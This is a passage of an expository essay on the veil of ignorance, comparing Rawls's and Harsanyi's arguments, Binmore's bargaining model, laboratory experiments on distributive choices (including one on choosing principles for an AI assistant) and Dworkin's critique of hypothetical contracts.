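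### People who might never live

When every option contains the same number of people, it makes no difference whether a utilitarian maximizes average or total utility. Suppose instead that a society can have either three people with a utility of 24 each or six people with a utility of 16 each.

| | Three people at 24 | Six people at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 72 | 96 |

A chooser who is certain to be one of the people alive can expect 24 in the smaller society and 16 in the larger one. She picks the smaller, which has the higher average.

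Now suppose that she has an equal chance of being any of six possible people. If she picks the smaller society, three of the six never live. Counting this as 0, she can expect

½ × 24 + ½ × 0 = 12

from the smaller society and 16 from the larger one, so she picks the larger. Since she divides by six in both cases, she always ranks the societies by their totals. Both choosers are impartial and both maximize expected utility. They disagree only because one of them might never be born.

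The 0 in the calculation needs a defense, because the zero on a vNM scale is arbitrary. We could subtract 10 from every utility, and the smaller society would then have three people at 14 and the larger one six people at 6. The smaller society would still have the higher average, but it would now also have the higher total, 42 against 36. To compare totals, we need to know what level of utility is no better or worse for someone than never living. On the original scale, the chooser who might never live prefers the larger society only if that level is below 8.

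One could reply that the question makes no sense. We can imagine a history in which we were never born, but nothing in it could go well or badly for us. Anyone who finds this convincing will let the chooser assume that she exists. According to course notes from Pomona College, Rawls thinks the parties would prefer average to total utility, since maximizing the total might mean choosing an extremely crowded and unhappy world. He therefore compares his principles with average utilitarianism.

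The average principle also has an odd consequence. If a fourth person with a utility of 20 joins the three who have 24 each, the average falls to 23, so the outcome is worse under the principle, even though nobody has lost anything and the newcomer may have an excellent life. It is also worse under maximin, because the lowest utility falls from 24 to 20. Neither rule was designed for choosing how many people there should be, and the veil of ignorance doesn't help until somebody has decided whether the chooser might be a person who never lives.

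### What is on the list

Rawls's parties choose from a list that includes his own two principles, several versions of utilitarianism, perfectionism (which promotes human excellence), intuitionism (which weighs several principles against one another case by case), egoism, and some mixtures. They compare the options in pairs and agree on the one that survives.

Some formal requirements narrow the choice of principles. A principle can't contain proper names, for example, so nobody can propose that everyone serve Antoinette. It also has to rank conflicting claims and be simple enough for ordinary citizens to apply.

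A comparison like this can find only the best option on the list, and Rawls admitted that this was not a satisfactory way to proceed. He mostly compared his principles with classical and average utilitarianism. If the only options are the difference principle and average utility, the parties must choose between A, where the lowest class has 12, and C, where it has 4, and that gap makes caution look attractive.

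The mixed principle that selected B earlier, average utility with a guaranteed minimum, offers them a middle option, and groups in laboratory experiments often choose it. What it selects depends on how high the minimum is set.

| Guaranteed minimum | Societies that qualify | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | A, B and C | C |
| Above 4, up to 10 | A and B | B |
| Above 10, up to 12 | A | A |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, maximin is no longer a rational strategy once the alternatives guarantee basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum, so Rawls needs other arguments against the mixed principle. He appealed to reciprocity, and he also objected that the principle leaves the minimum to people's judgment, so that someone setting it may be following the difference principle without realizing it. The worry is real, since moving the minimum in the table can produce any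 of the three verdicts. But one can set a minimum by asking what people need. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls put a principle of basic needs ahead of his first principle. It requires society to meet citizens' needs at least far enough for them to understand their rights and make good use of them. If that standard is definite enough for Rawls, a supporter of the mixed principle can use it too. If it sets the minimum at an income of 10, she will choose B.

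### Principles that people can keep

Gustafsson's coin toss raised the question of whether Alice has to accept the result if she loses. Rawls makes the agreement permanent and has the parties assume that everyone will comply with it. Because they can't back out later, they must consider how hard complying might be, and may agree only to principles they expect to be able to live by willingly, wherever they end up. Rawls calls this difficulty the strains of commitment. Someone who votes for C hoping to get 48, but plans to rebel if she gets 4, is agreeing in bad faith.

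This argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. A bold chooser might accept the risk of an income of 4 for a chance at 48. She would still have to predict how she would behave if she had to live on 4, year after year, among people who had twelve times as much.

She would also know the reason for it. Rawls requires that everybody know the principles of their society and the grounds for them, a condition he calls publicity. In C, people at the bottom would know that society had left them there because others gained more than they lost. Rawls expects them to resent this and to lose some of their self-respect, which he thinks is perhaps the most important primary good. He concludes that a society openly run on the principle of average utility would be less stable than one run on his own principles.

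Utilitarians have several answers. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it might be better if only "an enlightened few" knew that utility was the standard. Rawls rules this out because he thinks free people should understand the basis of the laws that coerce them. Other utilitarians reply that religions have for centuries persuaded people to make great sacrifices, so education might persuade them to do the same for the general welfare.

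A utilitarian can also count resentment as a loss of utility. If we again treat income as utility, C has an average of 24 and B has 20. If public knowledge of the reasons for C makes people miserable enough to lower its average by more than 4, utilitarians will recommend B under the average utility principle. Publicity would then change their recommendation without refuting their principle.

The strains also fall on people in the highest class in A, who have 12 and know that they could have had 48. Rawls has to say that an income of 4 is harder to accept than missing out on 36, which is plausible if 4 doesn't cover a person's needs. It is much less plausible that people could willingly live on 12 but not on 10. So the strains of commitment, like the threat of intolerable outcomes, give the parties little reason to prefer A to B.

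### Tossing the coin again

The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore thinks Rawls should have taken the strains of commitment much further. In *Social Contract I*, Binmore (1989) asks why people should regard themselves as committed to a contract they only imagine making. Harsanyi appeals to moral commitment and Rawls to a natural duty. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) replies that we are not entitled to invent an enforcer. He finds that bargaining behind the veil leads to a utilitarian outcome if some outside power enforces the agreement and an egalitarian one if nobody does.

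He sets out the reasoning in a chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues. Two people, Antoinette and Bernard, bargain while pretending not to know which of them is which. They choose among the same three arrangements as before: 12 for each, 10 for her and 30 for him, or 30 for her and 10 for him. They imagine that a fair coin will decide who is whom.

Suppose first that a government will enforce whatever they agree on. Each of them has an expected income of 20 under either of the unequal arrangements and only 12 under the equal one. Expected income is half the sum of the two incomes, so they both want the arrangement with the largest sum, which makes their agreement utilitarian.

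Suppose there is no government, and the players agree on 10 for Antoinette and 30 for Bernard. Once the coin falls, the player who turns out to be Antoinette has no reason to accept the 10, because another toss would be worth 20 to her. If she got a second toss and won it, the other player would have the same reason to demand a third. The demands stop only if each player gets the same amount however the coin falls. Promising 30 to one player whoever he turned out to be would meet this condition, but the other player would refuse, so the only agreement left is 12 for each.

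The players in this derivation arrive at equality even though they never use maximin and aren't averse to risk. They maximize expected utility throughout, as Harsanyi recommends. Binmore concludes that Rawls would have ended up a utilitarian if he had accepted the usual theory of choice and kept his assumptions about commitment. He could have kept his egalitarian conclusion by giving up those assumptions.

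Binmore's outcome can differ from Rawls's. Suppose Antoinette and Bernard could also have 13 and 30. Rawls would prefer this to 12 for each, since the inequality helps the person who has less. Binmore's players couldn't keep to it, because whoever got 13 would ask for another toss. They would have to bring Bernard down to 13 as well, even if the other 17 went to waste. Binmore's outcome is sure to match Rawls's only if taking from one person can always make the other better off.

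A more basic objection is that Bernard can refuse when Antoinette calls for another toss, since he has 30 and no reason to risk it. Binmore answers that real agreements hold because people deal with each other repeatedly. He compares people to vampire bats, which share blood with hungry roostmates and are much more likely to help a bat that has helped them before. If Bernard keeps the 30, Antoinette can stop cooperating with him.

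The strength of this threat depends on how much Bernard needs her. If he can manage without her, he can keep his 30. Binmore accepts this because he thinks fairness evolved as a way of balancing power and cannot replace power. Rawls can't accept it so easily, since he introduced the veil partly so that people like Matthew the trumpeter could not profit from their threats.

In Binmore's theory, power also affects how people compare utilities. His two results assume that both players compare Antoinette's gains with Bernard's in the same way, and he attributes this agreement to social evolution. People imitate those who do well, until the comparisons they use behind the veil produce the same division as open bargaining would.

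Suppose that Antoinette and Bernard get nothing unless they agree, and that his share plus twice hers can't exceed 24, so at that limit he must give up two units for each one she gains. The standard solution for open bargaining, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the division that makes the product of their shares largest, which here is 12 for Bernard and 6 for Antoinette. On Binmore's account, people will come to count one unit for her as equal to two for him. Egalitarians can then approve of the division because both gain equally by this standard, and utilitarians can approve because no other division has a higher weighted total.

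If an invention then lets them share 24 units one for one, the two rules give different answers. Equalizing weighted gains gives Bernard 16 and Antoinette 8, while maximizing the weighted total gives Antoinette all 24. Once people's comparisons have adjusted to the new situation, 12 each satisfies both rules, and this is again what open bargaining would produce. Binmore says that, given enough time, this process removes all moral content from the original position, so fairness makes a difference only until the comparisons have adjusted.

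Rawls would reject the idea that people keep agreements only under threat, because he thinks citizens of a just society have a sense of justice that moves them to comply. But if their sense of justice could bind them to any agreement, it could bind them to the result of the coin toss, and Binmore's argument for equality would fail. Rawls needs people who willingly accept some losses for the sake of a fair agreement, but not very severe ones. Such people might keep an agreement that left them with 10 but not one that left them with 4. If they also wanted the highest average among the agreements they would keep, they would choose B.

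## What do real people choose when they do not know their place?

Groups of students have faced a similar choice in the laboratory, and most groups settled on a rule that picks B. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested two of Rawls's claims as predictions about ordinary people: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports a longer series of 98 experiments at four universities in Canada, the United States and Poland.

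### Five students and a hidden list of incomes

Students in groups of five read about four principles. The first maximizes the lowest income, and the second maximizes the average income. The third maximizes the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and the fourth maximizes it while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. The students had to pass a test on the principles before they could continue.

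In most versions, each student then made four practice choices alone. After each choice, the student drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned an income class, and the student received one dollar for every $10,000 of income. It also listed what the other principles would have paid. On one sample slip for the lowest class, the highest average paid $0.60, a guaranteed minimum of $10,000 paid $1.00, and the highest floor paid $1.30.

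The group then chose a principle together, with more money at stake. The students knew that a random draw would put each of them in one of five classes, but they did not know what incomes the classes would have. They could add principles to the list. They talked for about 25 minutes on average, then voted by secret ballot. If they all agreed, the experimenters drew a set of incomes that fitted their principle. Otherwise the experimenters drew a set at random.

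Rawls's first prediction largely held. Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous decision, 76 reached one. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to stop talking and vote after five minutes.

His second prediction failed. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximize the lowest income. Ten chose to maximize the average, and about three in four chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum. With a minimum of 8, a group following that last principle would pick B from our three societies.

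This veil is thicker than Harsanyi's in that it hides the incomes as well as the student's own place, but much thinner than Rawls's in that the students still knew their talents, tastes and politics. For some groups the experimenters also hid the chances of ending up in each place. They told the members that their income would depend on how well they did at a task, but did not say that the task was correcting spelling mistakes in the prose of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Someone who didn't know whether to expect mathematics or manual work had little basis for estimating where she would end up.

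In other versions, Frohlich and Oppenheimer reduced the lowest incomes in the practice choices, or credited each student with $40 and had the group decide how to distribute losses from it. They expected both changes to draw attention to the floor and so favor Rawls's principle. They also ran a version that never mentioned justice, in case students were trying to please them. Only one group in 81 chose to maximize the floor, so none of these changes can have made that principle popular.

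### Why a guaranteed minimum?

The students worried about people going hungry, but they also worried that too high a minimum would discourage work. One student wanted to be rich, but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry". The remarks about work are odd, because in most versions nobody had to work for the money. The students seem to have been thinking about the countries they lived in as well as what was in the bag.

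Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote an explanation that Hare gave in 1973. People insure their houses against fire because they want to rule out a calamity. The same motive is a reason to guarantee everyone an acceptable income, but not to keep raising the lowest income at any cost to everyone else.

The result counts against Rawls more clearly than against Harsanyi. Frohlich and Oppenheimer presented Harsanyi's principle to the students as maximizing average income, but a chooser who maximizes average utility also picks B if her risk-aversion coefficient is 2. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected something like this, partly because of a theoretical result that Roger Howe and John Roemer published in 1981. Howe and Roemer's result implies that people behind the veil will settle on a minimum income but no maximum if they are moderately averse to risk.

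It is unlikely, though, that the students were cautious because they needed the money, since the difference between $0.60 and $1.00 is too small to matter much to anyone. Either they treated the figures as the yearly incomes they represented, or they thought that a society owes everyone a minimum, and we cannot tell which from the votes alone.

The groups also disagreed about how high the minimum should be. Among those that named a figure, it averaged $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland and $11,272 in Florida, but $19,733 in Poland. The Polish minimum was about 1.8 times as high as the North American one, though a dollar figure may have meant something different to students in Warsaw. A difference of that size can lead groups to choose differently even when they follow the same principle. If one group wants a minimum of 6 and another wants 1.8 times as much, or 10.8, the first will choose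 B and the second will choose A.

Later experiments have rarely found much support for the difference principle either. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) found that 13.7 percent of her participants behaved as it requires, and Traub and colleagues (2005) found 9 percent. *Social Position and Distributive Justice* (Swope, Cadigan and colleagues) used a simpler task, in which one person divides a sum of money, to test whether choices behind a laboratory veil fitted Rawls's idea of justice. It found preferences that were less averse to risk than that idea implies.

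### The greater good

Two more recent sets of experiments appear to support opposite conclusions. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth person off a bridge into its path. Relatively few people approve of pushing.

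Huang and colleagues asked some participants to imagine that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and to say what they would want for purely selfish reasons. Pushing gives them a five-in-six chance of living, compared with one in six if nobody is pushed. These participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, with no veil, and approved of pushing more often than people who had gone straight to it.

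Huang and colleagues found the same shift in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real donation. Marketplace (2020) reports that for the $200 donation, participants behind the veil had a one-in-three chance of being an American whom the money would help and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian whom it would help. They were more likely to give the money to the Indian charity.

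Thinking about odds might change people's judgments even if the odds were not impartial. To test this, Huang and colleagues used a case in which a self-driving car can save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Behind the veil, participants had nine chances in ten of being a pedestrian. A comparison group did the same exercise with nine chances in ten of being the passenger. Participants with impartial odds were more likely to approve of saving the nine.

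Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, applied the method to a dilemma in which a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives just before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 people, participants who first imagined having an even chance of being either patient were more willing to save the younger one. Older participants had opposed this, and the exercise reversed their view.

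### The worst off

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people online across five studies and asked them to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some with far more trees than others, and earned a bonus that grew with the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, by helping in the rich fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players.

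Some participants chose a principle before learning which field was theirs, and others chose after. Those who didn't know were more likely to choose the principle that helps the worst off. Their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high in the first study and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. For example, odds 2.6 times as high would raise a share of 50 percent to about 72 percent.

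The choice had lower stakes than it appeared to, because the three other players were computer programs and, in the first study, the experimenters paid everyone the maximum harvest bonus of £1.50 regardless of their choice. The participants did not know this when they chose.

Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. They asked participants to explain their choices, and had raters record who mentioned fairness or equality. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk, measured by a questionnaire, accounted for 6.5 percent.

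The comparison is less decisive than it looks because participants explained their choices after making them. A participant who has just voted to help "the players who are most disadvantaged" has an obvious reason to mention fairness, even if she voted that way to protect herself. In the fourth study, the experimenters told participants that the other players were computer programs. Those behind the veil still chose to help the worst off more often than those who knew their fields, although no other person could benefit.

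Concern for others probably matters too. Weidinger and colleagues cite Schildberg-Hörisch's finding that people behind a veil gave the worst off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

In the fifth study, the experimenters kept the charts of each principle's results but replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B". With these labels, the veil made no statistically significant difference to the choice. The study had only 235 people, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result still suggests that the veil's effect depended partly on the words "most disadvantaged".

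### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Experimenters | Options | What people knew of the chances | Stakes | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Four principles, plus any the group added | A random class with unknown incomes, or an unknown task | Cash | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues (2019) | Two actions | Exact odds of being each person | Mostly imaginary, with one real donation | No |
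| Weidinger and colleagues | Two principles | One of four fields, unknown until after the choice | A bonus that seemed to depend on the choice | No |

The most important difference is that Huang and colleagues' cases do not make people choose between a higher average and a better worst place. On the footbridge, the worst outcome is death whether or not anybody pushes, so simple maximin can't decide between the two actions. The lexical version then compares the second-worst place, where a person lives if somebody pushes and dies if nobody does, so it favors pushing. The same reasoning favors saving the nine pedestrians over the passenger.

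The ventilator case is even clearer. If we measure each outcome by the age at which the patient dies, the two options are as follows:

Ventilator to the older patient: 25 and 80, with an average of 52.5  
Ventilator to the younger patient: 65 and 80, with an average of 72.5

Saving the younger patient gives both the higher average and the better worst outcome. Maximin and average utility lead to the same choice in all such cases, though Rawls would not have wanted anyone to settle them with the difference principle. So participants in these experiments can favor the greater good without supporting Harsanyi over Rawls. In Weidinger and colleagues' studies, by contrast, participants had to choose between increasing the total and helping the worst off.

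The comparison groups also differed. Huang and colleagues compared their veiled participants with people who judged the footbridge case as outsiders, many of whom object to killing someone as a means of saving others. Imagining an equal chance of being each of the six people involved weakens that objection. Weidinger and colleagues compared theirs with people who knew their own fields, half of whom stood to gain if the assistant maximized the harvest. In that experiment, the veil removes a selfish reason for ignoring the worst off. The veil can therefore move people toward the greater good in one experiment and toward the worst off in the other, because the comparison groups had different reasons for their choices.

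A vote for the worst off also doesn't mean that someone accepts maximin. The chooser with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 ranks B first, A second and C last. She would pick A and look like a follower of Rawls if she were offered only A and C, but she would pick B if she were offered all three, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups in effect did. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a principle that combines a guaranteed return with maximization.

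One experiment could separate these explanations. Every participant would choose between two societies, each with three classes of equal size, with the same money at stake and no discussion. Some would choose between A and C, where the society with the higher average income leaves its poorest class with less. Others would choose between a society with incomes of 4, 4 and 48 and one with incomes of 4, 48 and 48, where the poorest class has the same income.

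The experimenters would tell half of each group that they had one chance in three of being in each class, and the other half only that they would be in one of the three. They would also vary whether the options had descriptions or just letters. Each version would need one comparison group that knew its own class and another that judged from outside.

If the options explain the contrast, most people behind the veil should choose A over C but prefer 4, 48 and 48 to 4, 4 and 48, whatever they know about the chances. If stating the chances matters, more people should choose C over A when they are told that each class is equally likely. If the descriptions matter, fewer people should choose A when the options are labelled only with letters. Only a shift toward C when people are told the chances are equal would suggest that Harsanyi's equal chances, rather than impartiality in general, lead people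 to choose the higher average.

The experimenters would also have to set the order in which people learn things. Bruno and colleagues (2023) studied dilemmas about self-driving cars in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* and found that the veil's effect seemed to depend on this order. People also made fewer utilitarian choices when they were involved in the dilemma themselves.

### From choices to principles

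Some experimenters draw moral conclusions from their results. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that laboratory experiments can produce cumulative progress in ethics, and that a guaranteed minimum has some claim to be fair because people choose it when they reason impartially. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Weidinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that such evidence can inform which values to give an AI but cannot settle the question.

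Weidinger and colleagues are right to be cautious. Someone who thinks it is wrong to push a man off a bridge already knows that five deaths are worse than one. She objects to what the pusher does to the man, and an exercise in which she considers only her own odds of survival leaves that objection out. Her approval of pushing after the exercise supports consequentialism only if the exercise was a good way to think about the question.

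Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept a similar condition. They say their groups' choices have moral authority only as far as the experiment made people impartial, so they set out to check whether the students' backgrounds explained their votes. That check could reveal bias, but not whether an impartial chooser should know the odds or whether B should be on the list. Experiments can measure how much such details change what people choose, but deciding which details belong in the original position takes a moral argument.

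Experiments can still correct the factual claims that Rawls and Harsanyi rely on. Rawls's argument, for example, depends on people being able to live willingly by his principles after they learn their place. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment that tested something close to this over five rounds, with participants' status changing along the way. Behind the veil, people preferred inequality that favored the top. Once they knew their status, those at the top were satisfied, but those at the bottom wanted more equality. Their reaction is similar to that of the loser in Binmore's coin toss, who asks for another throw.

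Weidinger and colleagues found that whether people stand by their choice also depends on the principle they chose. After the harvest, the researchers gave participants new fields at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off, received that help, and were then given a rich field. Sixty-six percent of them stood by their choice, compared with 30 percent of people in the same position who had known their field when they first chose. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil, benefited from it, and were then given a poor field, only 29 percent stood by their choice.

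This is roughly what Rawls would predict from the strains of commitment. But the second round was hypothetical, and a £1.50 bonus is little evidence of how people would behave if they had to live on an income of 4 for life.

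## Can the situation be described without an eye to the verdict?

Nearly every feature of the original position that Rawls and Harsanyi dispute can change the choice between A, B and C. Rawls admits that he picks some of these features for their effect, writing in *A Theory of Justice*, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution" (p. 141 in the 1971 edition; p. 122 in the 1999 revision).

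Rawls is explaining here why the veil hides so much, so the remark is less of a confession than it sounds out of context. He adds that if the choosers knew particular facts about themselves, arbitrary accidents would bias the outcome, and he repeats that nobody should get more because they can make better threats. So the "desired solution" may only be an agreement that doesn't reflect anyone's bargaining power. Average utility would meet that condition just as well as the difference principle does.

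But Rawls also adjusts the description to get more specific results. When the veil leaves his choosers free to save nothing for later generations, he says that it "fails to secure the desired result", and he changes what they care about so that they give the answer he already had in mind. He also says that the merit of any definition depends on whether the resulting theory is sound, and he doesn't claim that his formal requirements for principles follow from the meaning of "right" or "morality".

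Rawls doesn't allow this kind of adjustment to the choosers' principles. Once the principles have settled a question, he says, we can't count the claims of self-interest a second time "because we do not like the result". But the philosopher who describes the choosers can still go back and describe them differently. Yudkowsky is stricter about CEV, since he tells designers not to choose a procedure by its output.

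### Fitting the description to our judgments

Rawls adjusts his theory and his moral judgments until they fit each other, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. Brink (1987), in *Rawlsian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, traces the idea to a 1951 paper in which Rawls already held that we justify a moral theory by its coherence with our other beliefs, moral and nonmoral.

*The Original Position*, a 1973 paper by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, describes how the method works. We start with convictions that seem right to us without our having derived them from anything, and we are surer of some than of others. Most people, for example, are surer that it is unjust for a state to execute its own innocent citizens than that it is unjust to kill innocent foreign civilians in a war. We then look for principles that explain these convictions and guide us where we have none. When a principle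 conflicts with a conviction, we may give up either, including the convictions we are surest of, though we give those up last.

A principle needs some appeal of its own, as well as a good fit with our everyday judgments. Dworkin says that if those judgments turned out to serve only to keep one class in power, this would discredit them and would not support the principle that this class should rule.

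The original position is part of what we adjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls once said reflective equilibrium "works through the original position". We use our general convictions about fair reasons to describe the choice, see which principles result, and compare those principles with our judgments about particular cases.

Suppose someone begins with two judgments about our three societies. She is sure that nobody should have to live on 4 so that others can have 48. She also thinks, less firmly, that it would be foolish to turn down B to save the lowest class from losing 2. She tries Harsanyi's description first, because it seems fair that nobody should know which person they will be. If the choosers have an equal chance of being anyone and maximize expected income, they pick C, which contradicts the judgment she is surest of.

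She could abandon that judgment, but she would rather change the description. She removes the choosers' probabilities and has them follow maximin, so they pick A. Nobody has to live on 4 any more, but now she is rejecting B to spare the lowest class a loss of 2.

Rawls's argument from reciprocity might persuade her that this isn't foolish, in which case she can settle on A. Or she might keep her judgment about B, restore the choosers' equal chances, and make them cautious, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. They then pick B, so her theory and her judgments again agree. Two people could therefore start with the same judgments and end up with different theories because one was more attached to her judgment about B.

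It is also too easy to fit a description to three societies. She could have reached B just as well with choosers who want the highest average income but insist on a minimum of 10. To compare this description with the cautious one, she needs a case she didn't use to construct either.

Society E has incomes of 9, 25 and 40. Choosers with a coefficient of 2 value E as much as a guaranteed income of about 17.0, and B as much as one of about 16.4, so they prefer E. Choosers who insist on a minimum of 10 reject E and stay with B. If she thinks about E and decides that it is better than B, she has some evidence for the cautious description that she did not build in herself.

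### What does an imaginary agreement add?

Critics such as Hare complained that Rawls had rigged the original position. If he keeps changing the choosers until they pick the principles he already wanted, it is hard to see how their choice supports those principles.

Dworkin's objection would apply even to a set-up that nobody had rigged. Rawls doesn't think anyone ever made the agreement, and Dworkin says a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value. On Tuesday you find out it is worth much more. A court can't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday.

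Hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who gives a transfusion to an unconscious man can defend herself by saying he would have consented if awake. But she is relying on what he wanted at the time. Somebody in the highest class of A, who has 12 and could have had 48 in C, is more like the owner of the painting. If we tell this person that he would have chosen A behind the veil, he can reply that he never made that choice and that he knows more now than he would have known then.

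One could answer that he has learned only his own place and talents, which he ought not to use. Dworkin thinks this answer faces a dilemma. If C is so obviously unfair that we may exclude it at the start, we don't need choosers to reject it. If it isn't, ignorance not only blocks unfair proposals but also changes what is in people's interest, making self-interested people prefer a safer society than many would want if they knew their talents.

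Dworkin allows that hypothetical agreement can draw attention to other reasons. If you and I discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short, you might say that I would have agreed beforehand to throw in the hand. You mean that this is the sensible solution, and that I object only because I expect to win. But then the argument rests on how sensible the solution is. Dworkin similarly asks what the original position could contribute if Rawls's two principles already fit our convictions.

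Rawls's answer in *A Theory of Justice*, which Dworkin quotes, is that the agreement matters because its conditions are "ones that we do in fact accept", or ones that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept. At the end of the book, Rawls says he is combining into one conception all the conditions that we are ready, on reflection, to recognize as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the agreement to the rules of inference in a proof. The axioms supply the reasons for a theorem, but we still need the rules to derive the theorem from them.

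This is a good reply. The best evidence for it is that Rawls's conditions can lead to a result he did not want, which could not happen if the choice merely repeated his opinions. The threat of intolerable outcomes and the strains of commitment give his choosers little reason to prefer A to B.

The argument is less rigorous than a proof, however. Rawls hoped for "a kind of moral geometry", but he later accepted that choosers have indefinitely many considerations to weigh and that the final balance is a matter of judgment. A philosopher who wants A therefore has some room to judge that the balance favors it.

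The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who also bases morality on what people could agree to, thinks Rawls could do without the veil. Apart from maximin, he says, Rawls's arguments depend on what reasonable people could accept while living in the society, and framing them as a self-interested choice distracts us from that. Scanlon's version avoids the artificial choosers but leaves more to judgment. The lowest class in B and the highest class in A both have a complaint, and we would still have to decide which complaint is reasonable.

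### The theory behind the agreement

Dworkin regards the original position as a "halfway point" in a longer argument, and tries to work out what lies behind it. A contract gives everyone a veto. A theory that starts from a goal, such as the highest average welfare, has no use for vetoes, because under such a theory we should do whatever best serves the goal. A theory that starts from duties has no use for them either, because there is no reason to expect people to discover their duties by consulting their own interests. So Dworkin thinks Rawls must be starting from a right.

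The right that Dworkin finds behind the original position can't be a right to anything in particular, because the choosers don't know what they want. He concludes that it is a right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions. The veil of ignorance protects this right because people who don't know their own class or ideals can't favor them.

Equal concern doesn't settle the dispute with Harsanyi, though it may well be what attracts people to the veil of ignorance. Dworkin himself says that people might disagree about whether equal concern requires equal incomes or the highest average welfare, with everybody's welfare counted on the same scale. He sees the original position as a way to test such claims, but somebody must first decide whether the choosers have equal chances and how cautious they are, and a right to equal concern doesn't determine either.

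Dworkin also has a partial answer to the charge of rigging. He thinks Rawls's method makes more sense if we treat moral convictions as a judge treats precedents than if we treat them as observations of an independent moral reality. If they were observations, it would be dishonest to drop one because it didn't fit, like a naturalist rubbing out footprints that spoiled his theory. A judge looks for principles that would justify the earlier decisions and also settle the new case. Officials owe the public a consistent set of principles, so they must give up a conviction that they can't reconcile with the rest, even if it still seems right to them.

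On this view, adjusting the description and the judgments together isn't cheating, but the result has less authority. Dworkin accepts that different groups will reach different theories, and that the same group may reach different theories at different times. Someone whose firm convictions point to C has no reason to defer to people whose convictions point to A. Brink names Hare and Peter Singer among the philosophers who object that Rawls's method makes moral facts depend on our beliefs.

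### Harsanyi's definition

The painting example doesn't count against Harsanyi, because he doesn't claim that anyone agreed to anything. His definition of a moral preference includes an equal chance of being anyone, so he can say that average utility follows from that definition and the rule of expected utility, whatever result he or anyone else wanted.

Someone else could define a moral preference as what a person would choose if she followed maximin and refused to use probabilities she had no evidence for. By that definition, preferring A would be moral and preferring C would not. Harsanyi needs to show that his definition is better, and he uses both methods that Rawls uses.

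Harsanyi says that "most of us will admit" that a man makes a moral judgment if he compares capitalism and socialism without knowing his own position under either. Most of us probably would admit this, but Harsanyi's next sentence begins "More specifically" and adds the assumption of equal chances, and soon afterward he adds the rule of expected utility. The shared conviction supports only the requirement that the man not know his position, and Rawls's choosers meet that requirement too.

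Harsanyi also judges descriptions by their results. He asks whether we get "a satisfactory concept of justice" if the choosers follow maximin, and he answers no because of what maximin would mean for the two patients and the mathematics student. Rawls had warned against relying on such examples. He wrote that every theory is probably wrong somewhere, so we should ask which is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi replies that this excuses mistakes of detail, but not unacceptable results that follow from a theory's most basic principles.

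That is fair, but he treats utilitarianism more gently. When Ramsey's calculation demanded too much saving, Harsanyi revised the utility functions. He responds similarly when Rawls objects that classical utilitarianism makes it our duty always to do the most good, and so leaves no room for acts beyond the call of duty. Harsanyi agrees that this is a serious fault, and he repairs it by counting the utility that people get from not having very burdensome obligations, so that a more relaxed moral code may produce higher average utility.

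Both repairs are plausible, but Harsanyi looked for them because he disliked the results. He could say that he corrects only his estimates of what people gain, not the principle, whereas Rawls gives his choosers new motives. That difference is real, but it would matter more if Harsanyi had measured the gains independently. Without such measurements, he can lower the estimates until the savings rate looks reasonable, much as Rawls can change the choosers' motives until they save.

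So Harsanyi needs reflective equilibrium as much as Rawls does. He also faces a version of Dworkin's question. Dworkin says that a contract designed to produce average utility adds nothing to the principle of average utility. Harsanyi's equal chances come close to such a design if we read them as equal moral weight.

### How much does the description decide?

Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational Choice and the Original Position*, take Rawls at his word, whereas Dworkin looks for a deeper theory. They defend the claim that a principle of justice is justified by being the rational choice of certain choosers under certain conditions. Their subtitle refers to "The (Many) Models of Rawls and Harsanyi". There are many because the claim doesn't specify the choosers or the conditions, and each way of specifying them gives a different model.

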